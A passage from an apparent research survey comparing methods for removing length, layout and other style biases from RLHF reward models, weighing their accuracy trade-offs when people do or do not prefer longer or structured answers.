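The corrections described above differ in how well their authors checked for this:

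| Source | What the researchers measured after tuning |
|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Length, preferences of GPT-4 and people, knowledge and reasoning |
| Li and colleagues | Length, two chat benchmarks |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Length, four other surface features, two chat benchmarks, truthfulness |
| *BiasReducer* | Length, quality, verbosity, sycophancy |

*BiasReducer* comes closest to what the survey asks for because it used two different starting models and checked sycophancy as well as length. However, Claude did not score the replies for confidence, the feature that changed in the Llama experiment. The figures for *Patterning in Practice* are accuracies on fixed pairs, so they can't show whether style can be removed from the reward without losing quality.

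Shinoda and colleagues may have recorded a small case of one style feature replacing another. With GRM's scores, the length penalty made Gemma 2's replies shorter than they had been before DPO, but exclamation marks rose from an average of 0.50 to 0.66 per reply. The same penalty had no such effect with FsfairX's scores, so the increase could be due to chance.

### What if people want the longer answer?

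These methods remove some style that people want. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to reward. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose structured replies about as often as reward models did. A length correction that improves accuracy when the shorter answer is better will usually lower it when the longer one is better, so its value depends on how common each case is.

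*ODIN* was 4.4 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model when raters preferred the longer answer and 6.1 points more accurate when they preferred the shorter one. By a rough calculation, it is more accurate overall if raters prefer the longer answer in fewer than about 58% of pairs. The share was 66% in its test data, so its overall accuracy was slightly lower. The share might be below 58% for a service that mostly answers quick factual questions and well above that for one that writes tutorials.

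Rescaling adapts better to such differences, because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If every answer to a request for a tutorial is long, none loses much reward for its length. But in a group that averages 150 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens still needs an R about 18% higher than an answer of 100 tokens to get the same reward. If the shorter answer already has an R of 0.85 or more, the longer one can't get a higher reward, because R never exceeds 1. The method could therefore discourage a thorough answer when a brief one already scores well.

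Layout raises the same problem. One recent Skywork reward model gives lists almost no bonus in general but a large one when the request is for a how-to guide. Dropping the list bonus for every request would remove this useful distinction. *BiasReducer* chooses its edits separately for each dataset, but all requests in a mixed dataset still get the same edits.

Removing a style preference from the reward is milder than penalising the style. If lists no longer earn a bonus, a policy can keep using them about as often as its baseline did, and the KL penalty encourages this. A style penalty can push a policy below its baseline, as it did when Gemma 2's replies became shorter than before tuning. Neither approach can satisfy everyone when people disagree about layout, so those who dislike bullet points may still have to ask for paragraphs.
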